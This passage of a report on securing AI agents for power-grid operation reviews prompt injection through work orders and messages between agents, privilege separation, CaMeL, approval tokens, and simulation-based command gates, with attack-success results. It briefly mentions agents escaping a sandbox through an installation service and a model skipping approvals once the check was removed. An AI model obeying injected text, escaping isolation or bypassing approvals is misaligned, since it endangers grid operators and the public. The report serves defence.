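It is uncertain how many AI players are too many. The paper gives the number of each kind in the stable case as three in one passage and six in another. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and they published the study as a working paper, before formal peer review. Their model can't represent overloaded lines or cascading failures, so the decline in its score does not represent a blackout. A RAND article for general readers overstates what the model contains by describing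 the work as simulations of "a working power grid". The article also suggests that operators without AI struggled to respond to the others, whereas the working paper finds that the small steps taken by operators without AI kept the system steady.

If several utilities used the same language model, its copies might misread a situation in the same way and all respond at once. RAND did not simulate this, because the players in its simulation made their mistakes at random. This risk is hypothetical, and control rooms that gave the model different instructions and data might get different responses.

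Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority could bring their simulated system back from the bad state by having several players change their actions together. Real grids have similar authorities, called regional coordinators, which monitor several operators and can organize a joint response, but they have to notice the problem first. In 2003, the system at one such coordinator, MISO, registered breaker trips on FirstEnergy's network as alarms, but staff missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to.

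## How can the model be separated from the power to act?

An outsider can open line 1–3 of the three-bus network by putting a sentence in a work order, because the agent that reads the order can also call the tool that opens breakers. Privilege separation gives these two abilities to different components. The component that reads untrusted text has no password or key for equipment and can only send requests to separate software, which decides whether to carry them out.

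*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. This standard doesn't rely on the model to recognize an attack. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists the failure to separate instructions from data among six basic design faults behind the threats to agents. Nobody knows how to remove that fault from current models, but privilege separation limits what a misled model can do.

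Security engineers call the software that receives the requests a reference monitor. It must receive every request, the model must be unable to change or bypass it, and it should be small enough for people to check thoroughly. A second language model is a poor choice of monitor because hostile text can mislead it too, as happened to the Haiku safety advisor in NRT-Bench. An agent that can run its own programs needs tighter confinement, since it might find a control-system password on the computer and bypass the monitor.

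### Limiting the tools

The simplest way to separate them is to give the agent only the tools its task requires, which engineers call least privilege. An agent that writes a daily summary of line loadings doesn't need a tool for opening breakers, so the monitor should reject any call to one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version, the action selector, in which the model picks from a menu of prepared actions and never sees their results. This works for a request such as "show the loading of line 1–3", but not for a study in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

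A tool list restricts the kinds of action an agent can take but not the targets of those actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports 14 cases, on simulated office and banking tasks, in which rules based on the type of action could not distinguish the attack from the user's task. In some cases, the attacker changed a scheduled payment during a task that also required writing to the account. An agent allowed to open breakers for maintenance has the same weakness, because opening line 1–3 and opening line 2–3 are the same type of action.

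Developers can also withdraw tools partway through a task. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a proof-checking program to work out when they must do so. The proofs compare an agent with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the hypothetical one.

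In one set of examples, an agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret. If the monitor withdraws the "send" tool after both steps, an injected instruction can send the secret out. Withdrawing the tool between the two steps still exposes whatever the agent had in memory at the start. It is safe only to withdraw the tool before the email arrives. Dongol proves this for any plan, provided that each injection causes a single tool call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secret or the monitor's replies.

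These proofs cover data leaks but not attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, which are the greater worry on a grid. The same timing rule should still help against such attacks, because a monitor that has already withdrawn the breaker tool will reject an injected call to it. But the agent then can't use the tool for the rest of the job, so an agent that must read a work order and then carry out the switching could not finish.

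### Separating reading from writing

Developers can split the work between two agents, one that reads the work order but has no control tools, and another that has control tools but never sees the order. If the first agent passes on a written summary, a hostile sentence from the order can still reach the second. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the first agent's output to a form that can't hold an instruction, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. For a work order, that agent could return a power line's identifier from a known list, a start time and an end time. Hostile text in the order could still lead it to return the wrong line.

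Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, separate reading from writing with ordinary software:

1. A gateway stores each sensitive document and gives the model a reference number and a short summary.
2. The model proposes an action that uses the reference number.
3. A policy engine checks the complete request and ties its approval to that exact request.
4. An executor, the only component that can reach the outside system, checks the approval and then acts.

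The tie between approval and request is a short code, calculated as

h = HMAC(k, ρ)

where ρ is the full request, written out in a fixed form, and k is a secret key that the model never receives. The request includes the action, its inputs, the user and the session. HMAC is a standard function whose output changes if any part of the request changes. If a misled model gets approval to open line 2–3 and then substitutes line 1–3, the executor calculates a different h and rejects the request. It also rejects approvals that are too old or already used.

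Ma and Schmid tested the system with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 31.5 to 0.6 percent, but so did the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 70.1 to 60.8 percent. Some hostile text can still reach the model, because the summary may keep up to 512 characters of each text field. A policy that is too coarse can also allow an action on the wrong object.

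An approval needs to specify the exact call so that an injected call can't use it for something else. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval permits the next message of any kind. An injected call uses it first to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. Similarly, if a grid operator approved "one breaker operation", intending it for line 2–3, an injected call could use the approval on line 1–3.

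### Two models and a fixed plan

Fixed fields are too narrow for many tasks, which require a model to work with free text. The dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, gives this work to a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. A separate, privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as VAR1, and the privileged model can pass a name to a tool without receiving the answer itself.

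CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea further. The privileged model writes a complete Python program before anyone opens the untrusted data, and a special interpreter runs it. For a maintenance request, the program might look like this:

```
order = read_work_order("today")
line  = quarantined_model("Which line is this about?", order)
study = run_outage_study(line)
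if study.within_limits:
    propose_opening(line)
```

A hostile sentence in the work order can't add a step, because the program already exists. It can still change the value of `line`, which determines what the program studies and proposes to open. CaMeL's second mechanism addresses this by having the interpreter label each value with its source and copy that label to anything calculated from it, so `line` and `study` are both labeled as coming from the work order. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check those labels against a policy. A utility could, for example, allow `propose_opening` only for lines that also appear in its approved outage schedule.

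*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on recent models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The tests used no data policies, so the results measure only the protection from fixing the plan in advance. The table gives the share of 949 planted attacks that succeeded against each model on MultiAgentDojo, the paper's adaptation of AgentDojo.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
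|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score of zero as proof of immunity. The attacks were fixed in advance, and in a large public competition, attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

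#### When one agent instructs another

Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, has the quarantined model summarize it, and tells a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. A hostile sentence in the database can't change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which trusts the whole message as a request and writes a new step to email the data to an outsider.

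Several grid agents could have this problem. For instance, another agent can use Wang and colleagues' MATPOWER agent as a tool by sending it a request in plain language. If the outer agent copies part of a fault ticket into that request, the inner agent cannot tell which words came from the engineer and which from the ticket.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model is never given the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded.

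#### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test of work with industrial equipment such as chillers. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Splitting the messages lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

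Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. In several cases, a second agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. In a grid study, the same fault could put yesterday's load into today's contingency analysis.

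Tasks that change as they unfold are hard for other defences too. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five of them on such tasks and found that every defended agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one. Routine grid studies probably suit a fixed plan better than most office work, because engineers know the steps in advance and can include the remedy for an overload as a branch in the plan. A fixed plan would work less well for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

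CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. A program might set a value to "safe" or "unsafe" depending on untrusted text, and the interpreter can miss that dependence and label the value as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features, such as variables that can change type, make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

### The Greek transmission twin

Mylonas and colleagues built the fullest test of privilege separation on a grid, a digital twin that models the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 46 lines. The twin uses measurements from public European and Greek sources. A language model answers operators' questions by requesting tools, and a governance layer of ordinary software sits between the model and the twin as the reference monitor.

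The layer allows only nine listed tools to run. By default, it allows five steps per request, after which the model must answer. It also requires an operator's approval for tools with side effects and requires every number in an answer to come from stored results.

Under the approval rule, when the model proposes a call, the operator sees a prompt on screen and the system creates a single-use token tied to that user, session and exact call. The operator approves through a separate action on the screen, so typing "approved" into the chat has no effect. The token expires after five minutes by default.

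To enforce the number rule, the layer gives the model each result under a label such as F1, together with its variable, unit and time. The model writes the label, and the layer inserts the value. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary. To avoid false reassurance, the layer never treats a missing measurement as zero, and if a power-flow calculation finds no solution, it reports that no assessment is available rather than that there are no violations.

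#### The tests

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including ordinary questions, malformed requests, missing data and failed services. Fourteen are attacks from twelve families, such as false claims of authority, reuse of a spent token, corrupted measurements and attempts to exhaust the step budget. They ran every task three times with each of four models small enough to share one graphics card, for a total of 1,416 runs.

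No run broke a rule, although the share of tasks completed varied by model, from 89.8 to 94.1 percent. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with almost two seconds for the model. In a separate set of 590 runs with Mistral-Nemo 12B, the model requested an unlisted tool 15 times under attack, and the layer blocked all 15 requests.

From the 1,416 clean runs, Mylonas and colleagues calculate with 95 percent confidence that the rules hold at least 99.8 percent of the time on this set of tasks. That figure is weak evidence about new attacks, because only 168 of the runs were attacks. Only one of the 14 attack tasks, accounting for 12 runs, hides an instruction in text that a tool returns, as in the work-order example. The design is a stronger reason to expect the rules to hold, because the layer treats everything the model writes as data to check and never runs it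 as code.

#### Removing the protections

Mylonas and colleagues also switched off parts of the layer to see what each one contributed, using Mistral-Nemo.

| Protection removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Approval gate | All 45 requests that needed approval ran without it |
| Check of arguments against the schema | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through |
| Tool list | All 9 attempts to use an unlisted tool got past the layer, then failed because no such tool existed |
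| Step budget | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, one of them 14 |
| Summaries and number checks | 9 of 132 answers contained unsupported numbers |

The 45 unapproved runs, which also occurred when the researchers removed the whole layer, do not measure how often attacks succeed. In 12 of the 15 tasks that produced them, an operator asks for a tool that needs approval. The model mostly did what the operator asked and skipped the confirmation, which it no longer had any way to request. The result shows that nothing else in the system would have supplied the confirmation step.

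Another comparison replaced the language model with a simple program that matched keywords to tools. Like the model with the layer, the program never broke a rule, but it completed only 77.4 percent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5 percent for the model with the layer. Without the layer, the model completed 47.3 percent, largely because its answers contained numbers that the results didn't support. The layer made the assistant more useful as well as safer, which CaMeL did not do in its tests. One likely reason is that the layer lets the model choose its next step after seeing each result.

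### Why a permitted action can still be unsafe

The four rules cover which tool runs, how many steps the agent takes, whether someone approved, and where the numbers came from. None of them covers what an action would do to the grid. The Greek tests also could not have revealed a dangerous command, because no tool in the system switches equipment, and the three that need approval only simulate the loss of a line or start a forecast.

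An answer can also follow every rule and still be wrong. In the 590 runs with Mistral-Nemo, the model chose the wrong data or arguments 11 times, for example by reading the solar forecast when the operator had asked about wind, or by simulating the neighboring hour. Each number was genuine and correctly labeled, so an attentive operator could have caught the mistake. In three other runs, the operator asked for a study with two lines out of service and the model proposed one with only a single line out. An operator who approved that proposal would get a correct result for a less severe outage than the one they had asked about.

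Suppose the same token system controlled breakers on the three-bus network. With a load of 110 MW, an operator approves opening line 1–3, which would leave the other two lines each carrying 110 MW, within their 120 MW ratings. Before the command goes out, the load rises to 125 MW. The token is still valid because the tool and the line haven't changed, but the command would now overload both remaining lines. Catching this would require calculating the command's effects at the moment of release. The tests also can't show whether a busy operator would notice a bad proposal, because the test software approved proposals automatically in the operator's place.

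### Separate networks

All of these designs depend on software that could contain mistakes. Network separation adds a barrier that doesn't depend on the agent's software. Utilities commonly divide their computers into zones, such as an office zone for email and planning and a control zone for SCADA, and put firewalls at the few points where data can cross between them. An agent that reads work orders belongs in the office zone, where a misled model has no direct connection to a breaker. But a firewall that lets a program send commands to the control zone will also let that program's harmful commands through.

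A one-way gateway lets data leave the control zone but makes return traffic physically impossible. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at the control end and only a receiver at the office end. An agent on the office side can receive live measurements and run studies on them, but it has no path for sending a command back. The gateway doesn't keep the measurements secret, and an agent that can also reach the internet may disclose them. Engineers also need some other way to bring software updates and new grid models into the control zone, and a case file that an agent has altered could enter that way.

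If an agent has to work inside the control zone, the utility needs to run the model there too, because a vendor-hosted model requires traffic in both directions. The Greek system shows that small local models can handle routine questions. An agent that has to send commands, such as one that dispatches home batteries, cannot work through a one-way gateway and needs a reference monitor instead.

An offline twin is separated further, with no connection to the grid in either direction. Andrew Bordine, head of grid automation at Actalent, recommends in Power Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* that utilities try AI tools on such a copy first. He also advises "zero trust", which means dividing systems by task and verifying every access request, even from inside the company. This is professional advice rather than a test result. Verifying access limits how far an intruder can move, but it doesn't stop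 a confused deputy. The twin must also be properly isolated, including from any shared software-installation service like the one OpenAI's agents used to escape.

A utility can combine these designs, and the gaps in the table below show why it would need to.

| Design | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short tool list | Calls to unlisted tools | Harmful use of a listed tool |
| Withdrawing tools before untrusted text arrives | Injected calls to those tools | Misleading answers |
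| Separate reader and writer, with fixed fields between them | Instructions that would otherwise reach the writer | A wrong line or time in a valid field |
| Dual-model pattern | Untrusted text reaching the model that has tools | Wrong values from the quarantined model |
| CaMeL | New steps in the plan and, with data policies, forbidden uses of untrusted values | Wrong values that no policy covers, and text that one agent passes to another as an instruction |
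| Approval of the exact call | Altered, reused or expired approvals | An approved command that is unsafe or becomes unsafe |
| Numbers inserted by software | Invented figures | Genuine figures for the wrong variable or hour |
| One-way gateway | Commands from the office zone to the control zone | Misleading studies and leaks of operating data |
| Offline twin | Any direct effect on equipment | Errors that people carry over to the real grid |

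## Can a simulation decide which commands are released?

The approval layer that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek twin checks whether a command is permitted, but not what it would do to the grid. A consequence gate adds that second check. Just before release, ordinary software tries the command on a network twin and passes it on only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. The gate would hold back the approved command to open line 1–3 if the load had risen to 125 MW after approval.

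The gate runs the same calculation on a command whether the agent proposed it because of a hostile work order or an honest mistake, so wording the text more cleverly doesn't help an attacker get that command past the gate. But the protection depends on how well the digital twin matches the grid and on which limits the gate checks.

### TwinGridShield

TwinGridShield, by Rafy, accepts four kinds of command, including a command to do nothing. The agent has no password for the equipment and can only fill in the fields of one of these commands. The twin then runs checks specific to that kind of command.

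| Command | Fields | Main checks in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch | Generator, megawatts | Generator and branch limits |
| Open a branch | Branch | Whether the power flow has a solution, whether the network splits into islands, branch limits |
| Shed load | Bus, fraction | Limits on total shedding and on shedding at critical loads |
| Do nothing | None | Whether the grid is within its limits now |

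Together, the checks define S, the set of acceptable states in Rafy's release rule. A state x belongs to S if

C(x) = 1, |fₖ| ≤ Fₖ, Pmin ≤ p ≤ Pmax and L(x) ≤ Lmax

C(x) equals 1 if the network is connected and the power flow has a solution. Each branch k has flow fₖ and rating Fₖ. Each generator's output p must lie between its minimum and maximum, and the shed load, L(x), must not exceed a fixed limit.

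If a command fails, the software sends nothing to the equipment. It lists the limits that the command would break and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It also logs every decision r with a code that depends on the previous code:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data changes. Altering one entry therefore invalidates every code after it. This reveals tampering only if someone keeps a recent code elsewhere, because an intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate the chain.

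### What the proof guarantees

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, provided that three assumptions hold:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only commands that the gate has released.
3. The twin exactly predicts the quantities that S limits.

This holds because the gate releases only commands whose predicted result lies in S and, under the third assumption, a command's real result equals the twin's prediction. The first two assumptions rule out any other route to the equipment.

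Those two depend on network design. They fail if, for example, the agent's computer also holds a password for the control system. A utility can search for such routes and close them.

The third assumption is never strictly true on a real grid, and it is least accurate with the DC power flow that TwinGridShield uses. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a least-cost dispatch calculated with the DC equations never satisfies the full alternating-current equations. Much of the discrepancy arises because the DC model omits voltage magnitudes.

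A weaker form of Rafy's argument holds if engineers can bound the error in the twin's predictions. On the three-bus network, suppose real flows never exceed predicted flows by more than 5 MW. A gate that releases a command only if the twin predicts flows of at most 115 MW will then keep real flows within 120 MW. The reliability of this guarantee depends on the evidence for the 5 MW bound.

### A test without a language model

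Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus network in 1,000 trials, half of them with a simulated attack. In each trial, Rafy set the loads at random, generated one proposed command, and submitted it to four defences. The table's figures for ordinary trials follow from the overall rates Rafy reports.

| Defence | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | In 500 ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
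| None | 421 | 40 |
| Schema check | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The 40 unsafe commands in the ordinary trials represent an agent's own mistakes. The text filter released all 40 because there was no hostile text to find. TwinGridShield blocked all 40 and released every safe command.

No language model took part. A random generator proposed the commands, so the 421 reflects how often the generator was set to pick an unsafe one. In ordinary trials, Rafy set that rate at 6 percent. The text filter's 210 also largely results from the experiment's design. The simulated attacks came in four styles and the filter could recognize two of them, so about half of the unsafe commands got through.

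The zero needs even more care because Rafy used the same DC model, loads, ratings and limits to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release. Any gate without programming errors would have scored zero. Rafy therefore presents the result as confirmation that the software follows its own rule, and Xia interprets it the same way. The accompanying statistical range of 0 to 0.76 percent does not indicate the risk on a real grid.

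The median simulation check took 0.18 milliseconds, and 95 percent took no more than 0.44 milliseconds, about as long as the schema check. Such a check would take longer on a large grid, but speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, because control rooms already simulate thousands of outages every few minutes.

### When the twin is wrong

Rafy's second experiment lets the twin and the grid differ, so its results are more relevant to practical use. The gate judged 1,000 new proposals using its original data. In one version, the actual load at each bus differed somewhat from the gate's figure. In the other, every branch's true rating was lower than listed. Rafy excluded trials in which the grid was already outside its limits before the command, which removed 159 of the 1,000 at the largest rating error.

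| Size of the error | Unsafe commands released with wrong loads | Unsafe commands released with overstated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The percentages are shares of the commands that were actually unsafe. Load errors did less harm than rating errors, which were all in the same direction. Some buses drew more power than expected and others less, so the load errors partly cancelled out in the line flows.

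The three-bus network shows how an overstated rating can cause the gate to release an unsafe command. The case file lists each line at 120 MW, but suppose the true rating is 20 percent lower, at 96 MW. With a load of 110 MW, line 1–3 carries 73 MW and the other two carry 37 MW each, so no line is overloaded. An agent then proposes to open line 1–3. The twin predicts 110 MW on the remaining path, which is below the listed 120 MW, so the gate releases the command. Both lines on that path then run about 15 percent above their true rating.

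The gate blocked no safe commands in either version. With overstated ratings, it couldn't have blocked any, because a command that stays within the true limits also stays within the higher listed ones. Operators therefore couldn't tell from the gate's refusals that the ratings were wrong.

The 30.09 percent figure depends on which commands the agent sends. The gate still rejects every command that breaks the overstated limits, and it wrongly releases only those that fall between the true limit and the listed one. An agent that makes small errors near the limits would therefore get a larger share of its unsafe commands through than one that makes large errors.

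Utilities do work with wrong ratings. FERC's *Docket No. RM20-16* warns that fixed or seasonal ratings sometimes overstate what a line can carry. FERC responded by requiring ratings that follow the air temperature. According to Texas RE (2026), the reliability body for the Texas region, reviewers have also found ratings based on inaccurate equipment lists, and ratings that companies had not updated during projects or after severe weather. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Releases Facility Ratings Best Practices Report* lists widespread uncontrolled outages and fires among the possible consequences. None of these sources gives the typical size of the error, so it is unclear how often a rating is 20 percent too high.

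An operator can add a safety margin. If the gate on the three-bus network treated every rating as 20 percent lower, it would compare the predicted 110 MW with 96 MW and block the command. But if the true rating was 120 MW, the gate would block a switching action that doesn't overload anything. Rafy considers this trade-off a matter of operating policy and also recommends checking how recent the measurements are. A margin sized for accidental errors may not be enough against falsified measurements, because an attacker can choose the size and direction of the error.

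### A grid that is already overloaded

TwinGridShield assumes that the grid starts within its limits. Suppose line 1–3 is out of service and the load is 150 MW, so the other two lines are each 30 MW over their rating. The agent may shed at most 20 MW per command, which is a sensible limit. Two such commands would bring the lines within their rating, but the gate rejects the first because it would leave each line carrying 130 MW, still 10 MW too much. The gate rejects even the command to do nothing, and every request goes to a human operator.

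Partial repairs are common. Rojas and colleagues gave a language model one attempt to fix grid cases with overloads and abnormal voltages. In three groups of cases, it removed every violation 0 to 23 percent of the time but reduced their number 31 to 54 percent of the time. A gate that accepted only complete repairs would have rejected many of these improvements.

Zhou and colleagues designed SiLR for such situations. It copies the simulator, applies the proposed command to the copy and runs a full alternating-current power flow. It then compares the result with both the grid's limits and its present condition. It returns "pass" if no violation remains, "safe progress" if some remain but the grid is no worse, and "fail" otherwise. After a failure, the agent can propose another command, up to three per step in the tests.

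The definition of "no worse" is the core of the design. Let O be the set of overloaded branches and σᵢ the severity of the overload on branch i. SiLR accepts a command only if

O(after) ⊆ O(before)

and, for every branch i in O(before),

σᵢ(after) ≤ max(1.05 × σᵢ(before), σᵢ(before) + 0.001)

The first condition is that no additional branch may become overloaded. The second is that no existing overload may grow beyond a 5 percent tolerance, which allows for the coarse steps in which the agent can change settings. This kind of comparison is called a product order, in which one state ranks as no worse than another only if it is no worse in every component.

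In the three-bus example, shedding the first 20 MW cuts both overloads from 30 to 10 MW and creates no new overload, so SiLR accepts it as safe progress. Shedding another 20 MW lowers the flow to 110 MW, which passes.

### Four rules on a six-bus grid

Zhou and colleagues compared SiLR with three simpler rules. The first accepts a command only if the grid recovers completely. The second adds up all the overloads and accepts a command if the total doesn't rise, or rises only by a set allowance. The third forbids new overloads but doesn't limit how far existing ones grow. In each run, the language model Qwen3-14B had eight steps to bring the grid back within its limits.

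The grid is very small. *Gym-ANM* (2021) describes it as a distribution network with six buses, three loads, two renewable generators, a storage unit and a fossil-fuel generator. The main comparison used three starting situations with seven runs each, and a broader one used 24 situations with five runs each.

| Rule | Recovered, of 21 | Recovered, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete recovery only | 0 | 0 |
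| Total overload, with the best allowance | 9 | 96 |
| No new overloads | 20 | 113 |
| SiLR | 21 | 120 |

The zeros in the first row follow from how Zhou and colleagues chose the situations. They searched 600 and kept the 24 that were solvable but needed more than one action, so a rule that required complete recovery could never accept the first action. Such a rule could work in another 153 situations, where a single action was enough.

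The total-based rule did much better on all 24 situations than on the three in the main comparison, so 9 of 21 makes it look weaker than it is. Allowing the total to rise didn't reliably help. The rule recovered 5 runs with no allowance, 9 with an allowance of 5 percent, and 7 with either 10 or 20 percent. The rule tends to accept an early command that lowers the total but leaves the grid in a condition from which the agent doesn't recover. In one such case, an optimization program started from the same condition and removed every overload, so recovery was still physically possible.

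Without a gate, the agent recovered the grid in only one of 21 runs. Each rejection makes the model propose something else, so a good rule can improve the agent's work as well as block harm. Three other small models, tested with SiLR on the three situations, recovered the grid in all 15 of their runs.

### Why a total can hide a growing overload

Suppose two lines are each 10 MW over their limits, and a command would leave the first 19 MW over and the second 0.1 MW over. The total overload would fall from 20 to 19.1 MW, so a rule that checks only the total would accept the command. But the first line's overload would nearly double, and the line might trip much sooner. SiLR would reject the command because it would allow that line to be at most 10.5 MW over.

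A different formula for the score would not solve the problem. For example, line A might be 20 MW over its limit in one state, while lines A and B are each 9 MW over in another. Moving from the first state to the second overloads a new line, and moving back more than doubles the overload on line A. SiLR rejects both moves. But any single score is either higher in one of the states or equal in both, so a rule that accepts every command that doesn't raise the score must accept at least one of the moves, as Zhou and colleagues prove.

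*ADMITBench* (2026) applies a similar principle to advice from language models in industry. It gives no overall score to an answer that fails any hard safety check, so good results elsewhere can't make up for the failure.

SiLR is so strict that if the only way to relieve a 30 percent overload on one line is to put a 1 percent overload on another, it blocks the command, although an experienced operator might well choose it. Zhou and colleagues looked for such deadlocks in 689 situations that combined overloads with voltage violations, and found an acceptable sequence of actions in every one. That is encouraging, but the situations all came from the six-bus grid.

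### Grid-Agent's rollback

Grid-Agent, by Zhang and colleagues, uses software to confirm before each action that the power-flow solver will still find a solution, and to check for new violations after the plan. If the plan doesn't help, Grid-Agent undoes it on its copy of the grid model.

The description doesn't specify how the software measures improvement, and the published pseudocode contains no rollback step. For the two lines that go from 10 MW over their limits each to 19 and 0.1 MW over, Grid-Agent undoes the plan if improvement means fewer overloaded lines but keeps it if improvement means a lower total overload.

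Zhou and colleagues interpret Grid-Agent's check as the rule against new overloads and test that version. It recovered nearly as many runs as SiLR but let through a larger number of harmful commands. In 120 constructed cases that shifted overload onto one line, it accepted 11, the total-based rule accepted 43, and SiLR accepted none. SiLR's result follows almost by definition, because its rule forbids this kind of change.

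When voltage limits also applied, the rule against new violations accepted 63.2 percent of 42,410 physically unsafe actions, compared with 40.6 percent for the total-based rule and none for SiLR. Zhou and colleagues assembled the set from unsafe actions only, so these are not the rates to expect in a control room. But score-based rules also allowed unsafe steps during ordinary recoveries. In the two hardest situations, every recovery under such a rule included unsafe steps, and in the worst case a branch at 212 percent of its rating rose to 282 percent.

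Rollback also requires a copy of the grid. An operator can close a breaker again on the real grid, but that doesn't undo an outage or relay trip that happened in the meantime. If an agent carried out a tested plan one action at a time, the grid could pass through a dangerous condition that a check of the final state would miss. SiLR checks each action before it takes effect, which suits real equipment better.

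### An agent that stalls

Zhou and colleagues also tested SiLR with a compromised model. They gave the model false orders that appeared to come from an operator, added text to every observation claiming that all readings were normal, or told it, either directly or through planted reference documents, to make only tiny changes. In 60 attacked runs, the grid never ended up worse than if the agent had done nothing, and recovery was never reported while violations remained.

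With 60 runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6 percent. The gate's design is a better reason for confidence, because the gate never reads the model's instructions or observations. It runs its own simulation, which the attacker in these tests could not alter.

An agent can still do harm by stalling, proposing changes so small that each one passes while the overload continues. This doesn't count as a successful attack in the tests, because the outcome is no worse than doing nothing. On a real grid, doing nothing can be dangerous. In 2003, one overloaded line in Ohio tripped after 20 minutes. Each step in Gym-ANM represents 15 minutes, so eight steps at that pace would take two hours.

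An agent can stall even without an attacker. In a separate test on building energy use, SiLR accepted everything the model Gemma 3 proposed in one situation, but the model never took the final action needed for recovery. Grid-Agent's results also show that checks can't make a model propose good actions. Four of its six models resolved every test case, while the two smallest resolved 63 and 44 percent of them under the same checks.

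A gate that refers only rejected commands to an operator won't raise an alarm about a stalling agent, because there is no rejected command to refer. A utility could instead set a deadline of a few minutes. If the overload lasted longer, the software would withdraw the agent's authority and either alert the operator or start a conventional automatic scheme.

The 5 percent tolerance leaves another gap. SiLR compares each command with the state just before it, so an existing overload can grow by up to 5 percent at every step. A line that starts 10 MW over its limit could be nearly 15 MW over after eight steps and about 48 MW over after 32, the number Zhou and colleagues allowed in their hardest tests. They acknowledge that the bound loosens with each step. Developers could prevent this by also comparing each command with the state at the start of the recovery.

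### What one steady-state calculation leaves out

TwinGridShield's DC model can't detect voltage violations, which are a particular concern with switching. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026) notes that switching decisions that look promising in a DC model may be infeasible in the full alternating-current model. SiLR's power flow includes voltages, and its rule can cover them.

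Neither gate, as tested, checks N-1 security. With accurate ratings, TwinGridShield would release the command to open line 1–3 at a load of 110 MW, even though opening the line would leave bus 3 without a spare path. To catch this, the gate could repeat its calculation with each remaining branch removed in turn. This would take about 20 more power flows on the 14-bus network, or roughly 4 milliseconds at the speed Rafy measured. Such a gate would also block some planned maintenance, so operators would need a controlled way to overrule it.

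Both gates also check one command at a time and leave out the swings and relay trips that could turn an overload into a cascade. A gate could run a dynamic simulation, but that takes far longer.

*AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a 100 MW load to a synthetic grid of 10,000 buses and calculated the cheapest dispatch that respected the voltage limits. The result passed the steady-state check, but 25 buses were close to their upper voltage limit. After simulated short circuits at four different buses, between 32 and 67 buses ended above that limit.

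The excess was at most 0.044 percent of nominal voltage, and the voltage was still settling when a simulation ended. The result shows that a least-cost solution can use up the margin the grid needs after a disturbance, but it is not evidence of danger. One simulated fault took about 33 seconds on a desktop workstation, and four in parallel took 77 to 79 seconds. Testing a command against 100 faults, four at a time, would take about half an hour on that machine, which is acceptable before planned maintenance but much too slow when a line is already overloaded.

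## What if the agent and its checker share the same false data?

A consequence gate reads the operator's state estimate and network records but never the hostile text. The agent usually works from the same estimate and records, so an error in either may lead the agent to propose a harmful command and the gate to approve it, even when both calculate correctly.

Xia calls it a shared-evidence failure when a gate working from corrupted evidence approves an action that would break a real limit. An attacker may have falsified measurements, or a record may contain an honest mistake. If the agent and the gate agree, the operator knows that both handled the data in the same way, but not whether the data were right. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. Xia cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often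 than they would have if their faults were independent.

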